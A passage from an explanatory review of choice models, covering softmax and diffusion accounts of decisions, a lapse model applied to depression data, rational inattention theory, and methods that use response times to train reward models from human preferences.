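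As before, different values of α and c can give the same product αc. Suppose the difference in expected reward is 0.5. Someone with α = 1.5 and c = 2 and someone with α = 3 and c = 1 both have a reward sensitivity of 3, and both pick the better action 82 per cent of the time. But the first takes 0.48 seconds on average and the second 1.91. A study that reported only reward sensitivity would not distinguish them, although the second responds half as strongly to reward and is as accurate as the first only because they are more cautious.

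Bian and colleagues applied their model to data from a trial of treatments for depression that also included healthy volunteers. In 200 trials, participants judged whether a cartoon face had a short or a long mouth. The mouths differed only slightly, and correct answers about the short one earned rewards more often. In the model, people can switch between an engaged state, in which they learn and accumulate evidence, and a lapsed state with zero drift, in which they pick either button with equal probability.

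People with depression were engaged less often than healthy volunteers and took longer to decide when they were engaged. Measures of brain activity were associated with behaviour in the engaged state but not in the lapsed state. Fitting a plain softmax would mix the two states, so lapses could look like weak sensitivity to reward. But these results depend on the model's assumption that people guess at random when their attention wanders.

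### Softmax without accumulation

Choices that pass every check on frequencies may still not come from accumulated evidence. In Matějka and McKay's 2015 theory, a person doesn't know what the options are worth but can learn about them at a cost proportional to how much the information reduces her uncertainty, measured by *entropy*. She decides what to find out and how precisely, and stops when more information would cost more than it is worth.

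Her choices then follow softmax with a bias. The noise level λ is the utility she gives up per unit of information, and the bias reflects her prior beliefs. She relies on those beliefs when λ is high and nearly always finds the best option when it is low. An analyst could therefore find stable odds across menus, a consistent ranking across deadlines and a clean separation of value from bias, and still not know whether a diffusion process produced the choices.

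The two explanations can both be true, because the cost of information describes what the person achieves and the accumulation of evidence describes how she might achieve it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues present their pairwise algorithm as a biologically feasible way of approximating Matějka and McKay's optimal strategy. Response times provide evidence about the accumulation explanation, since the diffusion model predicts a constant threshold estimate across pairs, which the softmax formula does not require.

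### Learning rewards from response times

Developers of language models often train a *reward model* on people's choices between two answers, using the Bradley–Terry model, which is the logit rule for pairs. Sawarni and colleagues add response times through the identity (2P − 1)/mean decision time = δ/β, which gives value differences up to a common factor. This helps most when one option is much better, because choices are then nearly unanimous but decision times still depend on how much better it is. Their method outperformed choice-only learning in tests with simulated response times. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, build a more general estimator on the same ratio. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports that choices alone aren't always enough for a model to adapt to a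 new person's preferences, but that adding response times makes this possible. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, recover the average preference of anonymous people with different tastes, provided they all share one threshold. They tested this on 13,793 real choices that 98 people made between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. The cosine similarity between their estimate and the average of the individual preferences reached about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for a logit fitted to the pooled choices. A shared threshold is a strong assumption, since some people are slower or more careful than others. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid this assumption by ranking response times only within groups, such as one person's answers. In simulations, their method matched the Bradley–Terry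 model with 61 to 83 per cent of the data.
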